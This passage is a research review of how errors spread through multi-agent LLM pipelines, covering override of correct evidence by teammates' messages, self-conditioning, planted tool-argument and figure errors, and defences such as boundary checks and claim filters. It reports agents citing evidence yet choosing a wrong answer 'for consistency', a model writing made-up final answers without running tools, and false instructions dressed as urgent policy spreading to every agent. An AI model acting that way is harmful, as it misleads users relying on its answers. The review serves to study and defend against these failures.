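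The failure to respond to the label matches Ganz and colleagues' finding that Opus improved only slightly when told that another model had done the earlier work. It also suggests that the simplest defence, a line in the prompt telling later stages to be careful, may not help much.

### Citing the evidence and then ignoring it

Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce overrides on HotpotQA, even though it makes the receiver go through the evidence. GPT-5.4's override rate rose from 15% to 32% when it reasoned step by step. In nearly all the overrides where Gong and colleagues examined the reasoning of DeepSeek and Kimi, the models cited relevant evidence but still gave the message's answer.

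One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang and W. D. Richter, is from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek noted both facts, wrote that its teammate "oddly picks" Wang, and chose Wang "for consistency". Another question asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. The evidence included a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010. Without a teammate's message, DeepSeek correctly chose 2010. After reading a message with the answer 2005, it quoted the league win and left out the cup win. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, but these cases at least show that DeepSeek had found the right facts in the evidence.

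Reasoning worked much better against contradictions that the researchers had planted. It cut DeepSeek's override rate on these from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. Perhaps a model's natural mistakes are more plausible than planted ones. If so, experiments with planted errors will overstate how well step-by-step reasoning defends against natural ones.

A message with a wrong conclusion can also contain useful work. When Kimi wrote the messages for LBMusique, 87 of its answers were wrong, yet its messages raised the receiver's accuracy on those questions by 10.5 points overall. They lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions that the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most of the cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, so deleting the whole entry would have removed the right answer too.

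### When removing a message pays

Gong and colleagues worked out how good an error detector has to be before a pipeline should delete the messages it flags. Suppose deleting a wrong message raises accuracy by *g* points and deleting a correct one lowers it by *c* points. If a fraction *p* of the flagged messages really are wrong, which is the detector's precision, deletion helps when

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*c* + *g*).

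| | BIRD | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from deleting a wrong message (points) | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Cost of deleting a correct message (points) | 20.7 | 25.4 |
| Precision needed to break even | about 66% | about 94% |
| Precision of the detector they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy before deleting flagged messages | 40.0% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy after deleting flagged messages | 46.0% | 73.0% |

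Deleting every message is the same as using a detector that flags everything. Its precision is the share of messages that are wrong, which is 61% on BIRD and 13% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Both are below the break-even point, and deleting everything did lower accuracy by 1.3 and 21.8 points, respectively. The 94% figure is rough because 2WikiMultihopQA had only 16 wrong messages.

This gets harder as the first stage improves, because the detector has fewer errors to find and false alarms make up more of what it flags. The check in the Tarn Optics example stopped 95 wrong identifications and 45 correct ones, a precision of 68%. By these standards, that would be barely enough on BIRD and far too low on 2WikiMultihopQA if the pipeline deleted whatever the check flagged. Sending flagged entries back for another search would lose less than deleting them.

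Deleting the message and giving the question to a different model worked better than deletion alone. On questions with a wrong message, changing the model added another 10.9 points on BIRD, 24.1 on LBMusique and 22.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Much of this gain came from choosing more capable models, although GPT-4.1 mini also did well on BIRD, where its accuracy alone was almost the same as GPT-4o mini's. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped less than pointing out exactly where it conflicted with the evidence, but a specific warning can only be written once the mistake has been found.

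These experiments all use questions with one checkable answer and evidence that contains it. A real search stage often returns incomplete evidence, and a longer chain gives later stages more chances both to catch an error and to repeat it.

### Mistakes in a model's own history

In the experiments so far, the wrong statement came from another source. When one model runs every stage of a pipeline, or a stage loops through its tools many times, the model's own mistakes also accumulate in the record. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that these mistakes make new ones more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning.

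The task is deliberately easy and requires no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

Almost all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the test were nearly perfect on the first step, but accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, a model would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake.

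Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of past errors from the effect of length. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the history contained more errors.

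The researchers suggest that this comes from how the models learn. A model that predicts the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a record full of wrong sums with another wrong sum, just as it picks up a pattern from correct examples. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed tool calls, cites a related finding that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again.

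Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies.

- **Thinking.** Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the program had removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not have this effect on Gemma 3.
- **A sliding window.** Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved Gemma 3 12B, and a shorter window worked better. This suits a task where the last total is all the model needs. An agent that needs an early detail would lose it.
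- **Checking.** Telling models to verify their previous total gave mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 in early turns, but the extra text used up the context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

The thinking models could presumably ignore their old totals because everything they had received was still in the context. A pipeline stage can do the same only if the pool keeps the original material as well as the conclusions.

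### How much of the harm is just length?

Adding failed attempts to a context also makes it longer, so a fair test has to compare them with harmless text of the same length. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Cost of Failure*, using Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, the simulated household from the study of fading plans. They stopped the agent partway through a task and inserted either one to three turns in which an action failed and changed nothing, or the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. In both cases, the agent then continued from the same point with the same number of actions left.

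| Inserted turns | Failed actions, change in success (points) | Neutral turns, change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 and −4.3 | −0.9 and −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 and −6.0 | −3.8 and −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 and −8.8 | −5.6 and −5.9 |

The first figure in each pair is for insertions a quarter of the way through a run, and the second is for insertions halfway through. The failed actions caused a further drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points. With three inserted turns, about two thirds of the total drop came from length alone. This supports Anchan and Sen's decision to treat all text as a burden, but it shows that their model leaves out the additional harm from failed actions.

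A past error doesn't always make the next one worse. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of those of the same type. Some of this may be selection, since an agent that can fix one kind of error once can probably fix it again. Still, a history that contains a mistake and its correction may be more useful than one that contains only the mistake.

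### A wrong counter that nobody corrected

Keeping a running total requires several skills, so it's hard to tell which one fails. Serval (2026) followed up on Sinha and colleagues' work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* by scoring each skill separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write the number of records processed so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its answers stayed in its context.

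The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either of the two machines, and its copying and addition stayed fairly steady. But its errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it. In some of these errors it missed a record it had seen long before, and in others it reported a new record as a duplicate.

Serval then planted an error in the counter, which had never failed. Around step 100, the program added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still exactly 10 too high up to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

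This problem differs from self-conditioning, although both start with an error in the history. The model still added one correctly each time, so by Sinha and colleagues' measure, every step after the planted error would be right. The final count would still be wrong, like the fees that agents in Anchan and Sen's ledger calculated correctly on incorrect balances. The model had also done roughly what the task asked, which was to continue the count. A stage told to build on earlier entries would likewise be roughly following its instructions if it built on a wrong one.

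Even true and relevant text could make the model lose count. When, before each message, the program listed the codes already seen, the model made fewer duplicate errors but lost count in all 20 runs. A block of irrelevant text also made it lose count in all 20. In a later 200-step test with the irrelevant block, 15 of 20 runs had counting errors. No runs had them when an exact reminder of the count followed the block each time, but 19 did when neutral text of the same length followed it instead. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and 4 of those 8 later made errors again.

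A design could use this by restating important facts near the end of each prompt. But Serval's program always had the true count. In a real pool, the reminder would come from an earlier entry that might be wrong, and repeating a false entry could do as much harm as the true reminders did good. The results also come from one small model, run without thinking, on an artificial task.

### Correcting the record without correcting the world

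Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, found that replacing errors in an agent's history with correct text can backfire. They took 319 points at which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They varied only the history, and the wrong value stayed in the saved plan throughout.

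When a truthful note identified the mistake and gave the right value, 66% of the next few values ended up correct, compared with 51% after a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the right value in the first place lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Both edits put the right value in the prompt. The rewritten history may have made the repair look finished, but the edits also differed in position and apparent author, so wording or placement could explain part of the difference.

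Correcting an error without reporting it may do no harm if the pool only holds text. It becomes risky once a stage has acted on the error, for example by saving a file or booking a room, because later stages then have to be told that there is something to undo. The same problem lasts longer in stores that keep false entries after the run ends.

### A wrong argument in a tool call

An error can also enter through a tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, created such errors with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After an agent wrote its first tool call, the program replaced one argument with a valid but wrong one, such as another city, another patient or a date 180 days away. An agent that asked for the weather in London might then get a normal-looking result for Manchester. The agent saw the result and could repeat the call if it noticed a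 problem.

Gurram paired each of these runs with a normal run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs from seven models. A validator program scored both runs. It determined from the request which calls the agent should have made, then checked the tools, the arguments actually used, any changes to stored data and the values in the final answer. Because the tools were simulated, it could recompute the correct results exactly.

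The share of failed runs rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered runs. This average includes many runs in which the altered call never took effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, usually because it wrote a call and a made-up final answer in the same reply. The change could hardly affect those runs, so a small difference in the model's failure rate is not evidence of robustness. In the 376 pairs where the altered run's calls all executed cleanly, failures rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents had got 277 of these tasks right in the normal run, and they failed 186 of those (67.1%) in the altered run.

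Across all the pairs, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, and in 157 of them the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The validator counts such a run as wrong even if the final answer is acceptable, which makes the effect look somewhat larger. But in 135 of the 157, the answer also contained values that the correct data didn't support. Unlike Gong and colleagues' receivers, these agents didn't have the correct data in their context until they requested it.

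Gurram also had three LLMs judge the same answers and took the majority verdict.

| Scoring method | Rise in failures, all pairs (points) | Rise in failures, calls executed cleanly (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Majority of three LLM judges | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Matching words against a reference | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The judges compared each answer with a stored reference, but the references described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", instead of giving the answer. A judge with only that reference can't tell whether the temperature in the answer is right, or whether the agent looked it up at all. The three judges also marked most answers wrong even in the normal runs (80.1% in the group with clean calls), which left few answers whose mark could change from right to wrong. Word matching did worst, because an answer about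 the wrong city can still share words with the reference.

Human annotators had the same difficulty. They agreed closely with each other, but they had seen the same references as the judges. Gurram checked 18 cases where the annotators' majority verdict disagreed with the validator. The recomputed data supported the validator in 16 of them and was ambiguous in the other two.

The exact percentages depend on the setup. The models were old by late 2026, and the prompt didn't tell them the names of the tools' arguments, which caused many malformed calls. Gurram also developed the validator while looking at some of the same data. These problems are less likely to explain the gap between the scoring methods, since all the methods scored the same runs. An earlier version of the study relied on LLM judges and estimated the overall effect at 3.4 points.

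## Experiments that follow a planted error through several stages

A wrong statement can override correct evidence after a single handoff. Over several stages, it can also change form. A later stage may calculate with it, explain it or leave it out, which affects whether anyone can still find the error. To follow these changes, researchers plant an error at a known point and look for it in every later output.

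### How a wrong figure becomes a conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, did this in a pipeline that writes financial reports.

1. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings.
2. The Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios from those figures.
3. The Writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words.
4. The Reviewer checks whether the report is consistent with itself.

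Their example is Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure was $63.1 billion, but suppose the first stage outputs $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses it to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% over the year, and the Writer blames the rise on supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer approves the report because its parts agree. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, costs actually fell by about 4%.

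This pipeline used predecessor-only reading, so the experiment doesn't measure a full pool. The Reviewer saw only the Writer's report, not the source documents. The full record might not have helped much on its own, because the researchers altered the figures right after stage 1 and the Researcher's entry would also have contained the wrong number. If the pool had also held the company's filings, the Reviewer could have checked the figures against them.

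The main test used 140 FinanceBench questions about real company filings. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Every stage ran on GPT-4o mini. Singh and Pawar then examined each stage's output with two detectors, a GPT-4o judge that checked for suspicious claims without access to the correct values and a program that compared the numbers with those values.

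| Output examined | Found by the judge (%) | Found by number matching (%) | Found by at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

In the final reports, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 altered figures (23.7%). Singh and Pawar conclude that each transformation hides the error further. That is probably true of some figures, since a growth rate is harder to check than the number behind it. But a detector also can't flag a figure that a later stage has left out. In a second pipeline, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, 96.8% of the altered figures were present after stage 1 and 60.7% were in the final report. Part of the fall in detection may therefore come from errors that were no longer in the report.

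A better judge finds more of the errors but still misses some. Given the Researcher's output, where errors are easiest to find, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the altered figures and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. The four models in this test found 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. A cost that is 15% too high can look reasonable to a reader who doesn't have the filing.

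### Checks between stages and a check at the end

In an experiment on boundary checks, Singh and Pawar ran the Gemini pipeline with no check, with one check after the last stage, and with a check after every stage. The checking program compared numbers with reference values and allowed differences of up to 2%. When a boundary check found a wrong number, it attached a correction and an instruction for the next stage to use it.

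| | No check | Final check | Boundary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Report quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar read this as evidence that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, the final check ran after the last stage, so it could only record errors already in the report, not correct them. The 2.3-point difference between no check and a final check is therefore due to chance. A fair test of timing would let the final check send the report back for correction. The reference values were as available at the end as at the beginning, so such a check might also have worked well.

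The boundary checks removed most of the errors, but they had a stored copy of the right answers, which few pipelines have. A check on who founded Tarn Optics would have no stored answer, so it would have to search for evidence and could fail to find it.

The quality scores are hard to interpret because the evaluator scored internal consistency without knowing the true figures. A report that repeats a wrong figure throughout can therefore score well, while a report with a missing number loses points. Numbers were often missing because in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an altered figure, the next stage deleted it without putting in the right one. The checks rejected a correct value only once.

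Singh and Pawar report a drop of 0.51 points in quality, from 4.44 with the final check to 3.93 with boundary checks. But the final check changed nothing in the reports, so its 0.28-point lead over the unchecked pipeline shows how much the score varies for other reasons. Boundary checks scored only 0.23 points below the unchecked pipeline.

### A formula for survival

Singh and Pawar also describe the spread of errors as a Markov process, in which the chance of each step depends only on the current state. The states are the forms an error takes: a raw figure, a calculated figure, part of a narrative, and an approved conclusion. If *s*ₖ is the share of errors that get past check *k*, the chance of surviving all three checks between the four stages is

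*P* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃.

The checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures, which gives

*P* = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

The formula predicted that 10.6% would survive, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and format changes that the checks failed to match, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B".

A more basic problem is that the rates can't be multiplied, because each is a share of the original 346 errors rather than of the errors that reached that check. The third check caught about 37 of the roughly 85 altered figures still in the Writer's text, or 44% of the errors it could have caught. Its rate out of 346 is 10.7% mainly because few errors were left, so that rate is weak evidence that errors in a narrative are nearly impossible to catch.

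The checks also tended to catch the same errors. The first check alone caught 75.4% and all three together caught 76.9%, so 23.1% escaped every check, more than twice the formula's prediction. Fewer than 23.1% actually survived because later stages dropped some of the figures that had escaped.

Under the formula, the first check should go directly after stage 1, which is also where the Tarn Optics pipeline needed one. The data support this placement for finding errors, but removing them took longer. After the first check, 70.2% of the altered figures were still in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. After the second, 24.6% were in the Writer's output, compared with 65.9% without checks. Nobody ran the pipeline with only the first check, so it's unclear how much of the final result depended on the second.

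### An error for one agent or for all of them

In a full pool, a false entry reaches every later stage both directly and through the stages in between. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a model for calculating the combined effect of these routes, called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). It estimates how each agent handles an error and then combines the estimates.

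1. Run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. Have a judge model compare the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, departures from the source, and irrelevance.
3. Estimate input assembly, which is how much the planted error and changes in earlier outputs alter what an agent reads.
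4. Estimate agent response, which is how much a change in what the agent reads alters what it writes.
5. Work through the stages in order, using each predicted output to predict the next input.

For each agent, let *f* hold the differences in all the sources that feed its prompt. The two estimates are then matrices *A* and *M*:

difference in input = *A* · *f*

difference in output = *M* · (difference in input).

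*A* and *M* are matrices because there are four kinds of error and one kind can lead to another. For example, a false fact in the input could produce an irrelevant answer. REPA fits the two matrices separately. This is useful for thinking about pools because a visibility rule changes what a stage reads, while a better model changes how it responds.

In an invented example with one kind of error, stage 1's output differs from the correct version by 0.40. Each earlier output that a stage reads has a weight of 0.5 in its input, and each stage passes on 0.8 of the difference in its input. Stage 2's input then differs by 0.20 and its output by 0.16. If stage 3 reads only stage 2's output, its own output differs by 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.064. If it reads both earlier outputs, the difference is 0.5 × (0.40 + 0.16) × 0.8 = 0.224, or 3.5 times as large.

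In practice, an extra entry would change how much attention the others get. REPA also forbids negative weights, so reading another affected entry can never reduce the predicted error. REPA therefore excludes one of the main possible benefits of a full pool, which is that a later stage could use a clue in an early entry to correct the mistake.

On three Qwen models, REPA ranked the experimental conditions well by how strongly they passed on errors. Its rank correlation with the measured results was 0.83–0.85, compared with 0.36–0.58 for the best simpler method, which related the planted error directly to the final output. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22–0.24 compared with 0.25–0.26. A designer could use it to find the arrangement that spreads errors most, but not to estimate how many wrong answers to expect.

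The same paper introduces ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark with 150 questions in each of ten settings. Seven of the settings are subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and three are sets of questions that require several linked facts. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 across the ten settings, but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

A separate test on HotpotQA, with the same three models and six ways of connecting agents, is the most relevant to pools. The researchers put a false fact either into the input shared by all the agents or into the input of just one. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the error was shared, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. When Qwen2.5-14B agents all exchanged messages, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8%.

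The shared error is closer to a false entry in a pool because every agent reads it, but it came with the task rather than from an earlier stage. A stage that reads a false entry in a pool can normally compare it with the original task, whereas these agents all received an altered version of their shared input. The drop of 16 to 27 points may therefore overstate the harm from a false entry, and the drop of 2 to 4 points may understate it. Measuring that harm directly would require planting an error in one stage's output, leaving the task correct and letting every later stage read both.

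Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. Without planted errors, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens and did clearly better on only one of the three models.

### Spread through a shared history

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to planting an error in a full pool. They tested six common agent frameworks, four of which give agents most or all of the earlier work.

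These experiments measure adoption. An agent adopts a false statement if its output states or implies that the statement is true, or if its conclusion depends on the statement. Repeating the statement only to reject it does not count as adoption. In the Tarn Optics example, stage 2 adopts the claim that the architect founded the company when it searches for the architect's university, even if it never repeats the claim.

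The planted error was an outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers added it to the standing instructions of the first agent, or of the coordinator in frameworks that have one, and counted how many agents had adopted it by the end.

| Framework | What agents read | Agents that adopted the error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | All earlier outputs | 89.2 |
| MetaGPT | Documents from several earlier stages | 100 |
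| AutoGen | A shared conversation | 100 |
| CAMEL | A shared conversation | 100 |
| CrewAI | Workers read directives from a manager | 100 |
| LangGraph | A supervisor sends work to one worker at a time | 100 |

The error spread even though the teams included reviewers or testers. An error can also reach every agent without a shared history. In CrewAI, the workers don't read each other's messages, but all of them adopted the error once the manager had it.

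In the two frameworks with a coordinator, far fewer agents adopted the error when the researchers planted it in a worker instead of the coordinator (15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph). A worker's error spreads there only if the coordinator passes it on. In a full pool, later stages read entries unfiltered, so an early stage's error would spread more like a coordinator's than a worker's. This is an inference from the design, because Xie and colleagues did not run the same comparison in the frameworks with a shared history.

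The near-total spread also depended on how authoritative the error looked. The notice was in the agent's standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. In other tests, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. When they stated it plainly, it almost never affected the final result, except on maths problems in MetaGPT, where it affected 46.7% of runs. When they presented it as company policy or an urgent security matter, it affected most or nearly all runs in every framework except CrewAI. A wrong founder's name from a search stage would probably spread more often than the plain claim but less often than the one presented as policy or urgent, because it has no special authority but later stages are meant to build on it.

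Xie and colleagues fit these results with a model from the study of epidemics. If an agent reads *k* others that have adopted an error, and each has a chance β of passing it on, the agent adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

With β = 0.4, one such source gives a 40% chance and three give 78%. The formula treats the sources as independent, but they aren't when later entries derive from the first, as in the Tarn Optics example.

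The model also predicts that an error will grow from a small start if βρ(*A*) is greater than δ, the rate at which agents recover. Here *A* is a matrix of which agents read which others, and ρ(*A*) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. This condition suits agents that talk in rounds, where an error can circulate. In a pipeline that runs strictly forward, no stage reads a later one, so every eigenvalue is zero and the condition can never hold. An error can still reach every stage, as it did in MetaGPT. The condition therefore doesn't help predict whether an error will spread through a pool in which each stage runs once.

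In a further test of late corrections, Xie and colleagues found that the error had affected 1.0 round on average when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They interpret this as growing resistance to correction, but an error left alone for longer will affect more rounds even if it stays just as easy to correct.

### Blocking doubtful claims

To limit the spread of errors, Xie and colleagues built a program that processes each agent's message before any other agent reads it. The program records where individual claims came from.

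1. A model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the program has already confirmed.
3. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. Claims that contradict them go back to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence.
4. For the remaining claims, the program follows one of three policies. The fast policy passes them on with a label saying they are uncertain. The balanced policy verifies them only if they come from an influential agent, such as one that summarises others' work. The strict policy verifies all of them.

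Verification uses a prepared knowledge base and GPT-4o mini. The table averages results for MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and compares them with those of a method in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it.

| Method | Runs with a usable result free of the error (%) | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32 | 12,749 |
| Fast policy | 88 | 21,227 |
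| Balanced policy | 91 | 30,844 |
| Strict policy | 93 | 57,610 |

The fast policy got most of the benefit of the strict one with less than half the tokens. But some of its results were weaker than its average. In LangGraph, for example, it kept the error out of only 58.3% of runs when the false claim looked like company policy.

Detecting errors helped little when the system couldn't block them. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but removed the blocking, 3.1% of runs ended free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection at all, and each run still used about 35,000 tokens. Singh and Pawar's final check looked ineffective for the same reason.

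The first claim in a new task is difficult for this design because the record contains nothing to compare it with. "The founder of Tarn Optics is Martin Hale, the architect" would neither follow from nor contradict a confirmed claim. The fast policy would let it through with a label, but the experiments with warnings give little reason to expect that a label would stop later stages from using it. The strict policy would look it up, and the result would depend on whether the knowledge base covered the company.

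### When later stages repair mistakes

Two studies of models' own mistakes show that a chain can also remove errors. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), a Planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an Executor solves the question after reading that answer, and a Critic reads both answers and gives the final one. Each later stage reads the full history, though it is very short. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model.

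Barrak counts a repair when a stage receives a wrong answer and gives the right one, and harm when it does the reverse. The rates look small because Barrak divides by all the questions, including those where there was nothing to repair. Claude's repair rate as Executor, for example, was 10.01%. For the 263 exam questions from AGIEval, the rates correspond to the following counts.

| Role and model | Answers repaired | Answers harmed | Questions handled |
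|---|---|---|---|
| Executor, Claude | 79 | 2 | 789 |
| Executor, Gemini | 10 | 2 | 789 |
| Executor, GPT-4o | 12 | 7 | 526 |
| Critic, Claude | 16 | 10 | 526 |
| Critic, Gemini | 21 | 2 | 789 |
| Critic, GPT-4o | 41 | 7 | 789 |

Repairs outnumbered new errors for every model in both roles. Across the eight pipelines, the Planners gave 377 wrong answers in 2,104 attempts, and later stages cut this to 228, a net reduction of about two fifths.

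Gemini made few repairs as Executor partly because it had few errors to repair, since it never followed GPT-4o, the weakest Planner. If each model made about the same number of mistakes in every pipeline where it was the Planner, Claude repaired roughly half the wrong answers it received, Gemini about 14% and GPT-4o about 8%. The best model for a review stage may therefore not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its own.

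This setup made errors easier to repair because every stage had the whole question and could solve it again. In the Tarn Optics pipeline, by contrast, stage 3 had a different task from stage 1 and no reason to repeat the search for the founder. Barrak also compares the pipelines with single models, but the prompts seem to have differed a lot. Claude answered 58.2% of the AGIEval questions correctly alone and 86.6% as Planner, though it saw only the question in both cases.

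*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested full-history reading on open-ended writing. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier outputs, then wrote an improved answer. The researchers did 250 runs with two agents and 250 with three, on ten subjects ranging from photosynthesis to blockchain. They split each answer into claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported claims.

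The score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third, so by this measure errors weakened along the chain. But judging by the average scores, GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, so the fall could come from the extra stages or from the order of the models. An additional test with six different orders helps separate the two.

| Last model in a chain of three | Final hallucination score in two orders |
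|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 |

Which model writes last clearly matters, but GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and about 0.33 when it wrote last. It therefore benefited from the earlier drafts, so some of the weakening seems real.

The three stages also lost a little correct content. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, slightly below the 0.792 that a single agent achieved. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims between agents and found that 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% weakened, 21.3% preserved and 7.3% made worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and omitting claims can by itself lower a stage's hallucination score. In 3.8% of cases, an agent spoiled or removed a correct claim.

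The measure may also miss the kind of error that matters most in a pool, because it relies partly on how similar a claim is to a reference fact. "Aldbourne University opened in 1962" is very similar to "Aldbourne University opened in 1891", though a second score from a judge model may catch the difference. The researchers also list runs with planted errors among their experiments but give no separate results for them, so the fall in the average score doesn't show what happens to a particular false statement.

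### Reporting an error or adopting it

The spread of errors is especially hard to measure when agents discuss each other's mistakes. Suppose the agent at stage 4 writes, "Entry 1 names the architect, but an optics company was more likely founded by the physicist." A judge told to flag every false statement may flag this sentence because it mentions the wrong founder, even though it begins to correct the error.

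A June 2026 preprint reported that showing agents all of their teammates' outputs raised the hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658, and called this contamination. The November revision, retitled *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), withdrew that claim. The original result seems to have been false because the judge counted agents' reports of their teammates' errors as hallucinations.

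Three agents planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination and told it to include that destination in every update, while the other two agents had the right one. Rodrigues no longer had the full outputs from the preprint, so the new analysis used a later version of the experiment. In that version, sharing all outputs raised the error rate, as scored by the original judge, from 0.289 to 0.554 for teams running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

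Three judge models from different companies then labelled each of six facts in every output. An output could assert a wrong value, attribute a wrong value to someone else, assert the right value, or not mention the fact. The share of mentions of a wrong value is the sum of the first two, so any change in it is too:

change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

0.200 = −0.021 + 0.220 (rounded).

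Sharing all outputs greatly increased how often agents attributed a wrong value to another source. It had no clear effect on how often they asserted one themselves (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of 50 outputs from agents that had seen the wrong destination, none asserted it, 49 attributed it to another source, and one gave the right destination.

Errors can still spread in Rodrigues, where 2 of 40 such outputs from teams running on Llama 3.3 70B asserted the wrong destination. In later runs, the effect on assertions was −0.051 if both judges had to agree and +0.016 if one was enough. Models assigned all the labels, and no human has confirmed them yet. The agents were also unusually well equipped to resist the error. They knew the right destination and their prompt told them to point out discrepancies, while a stage with no information about Tarn Optics would have neither advantage.

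The objection affects the other studies to different degrees. Xie and colleagues guard against it most directly, because their main count excludes statements that an agent rejects. They did not apply this rule when they first fitted their epidemic model, for which they counted every exact copy of a random codeword. Barrak avoids the problem because each stage picks one letter, which is either right or wrong. REPA protects its accuracy figures by telling the answer judge to ignore wrong answers that an output quotes and rejects. But the scores REPA predicts measure differences between two texts, so they can rise when an agent merely discusses an error.

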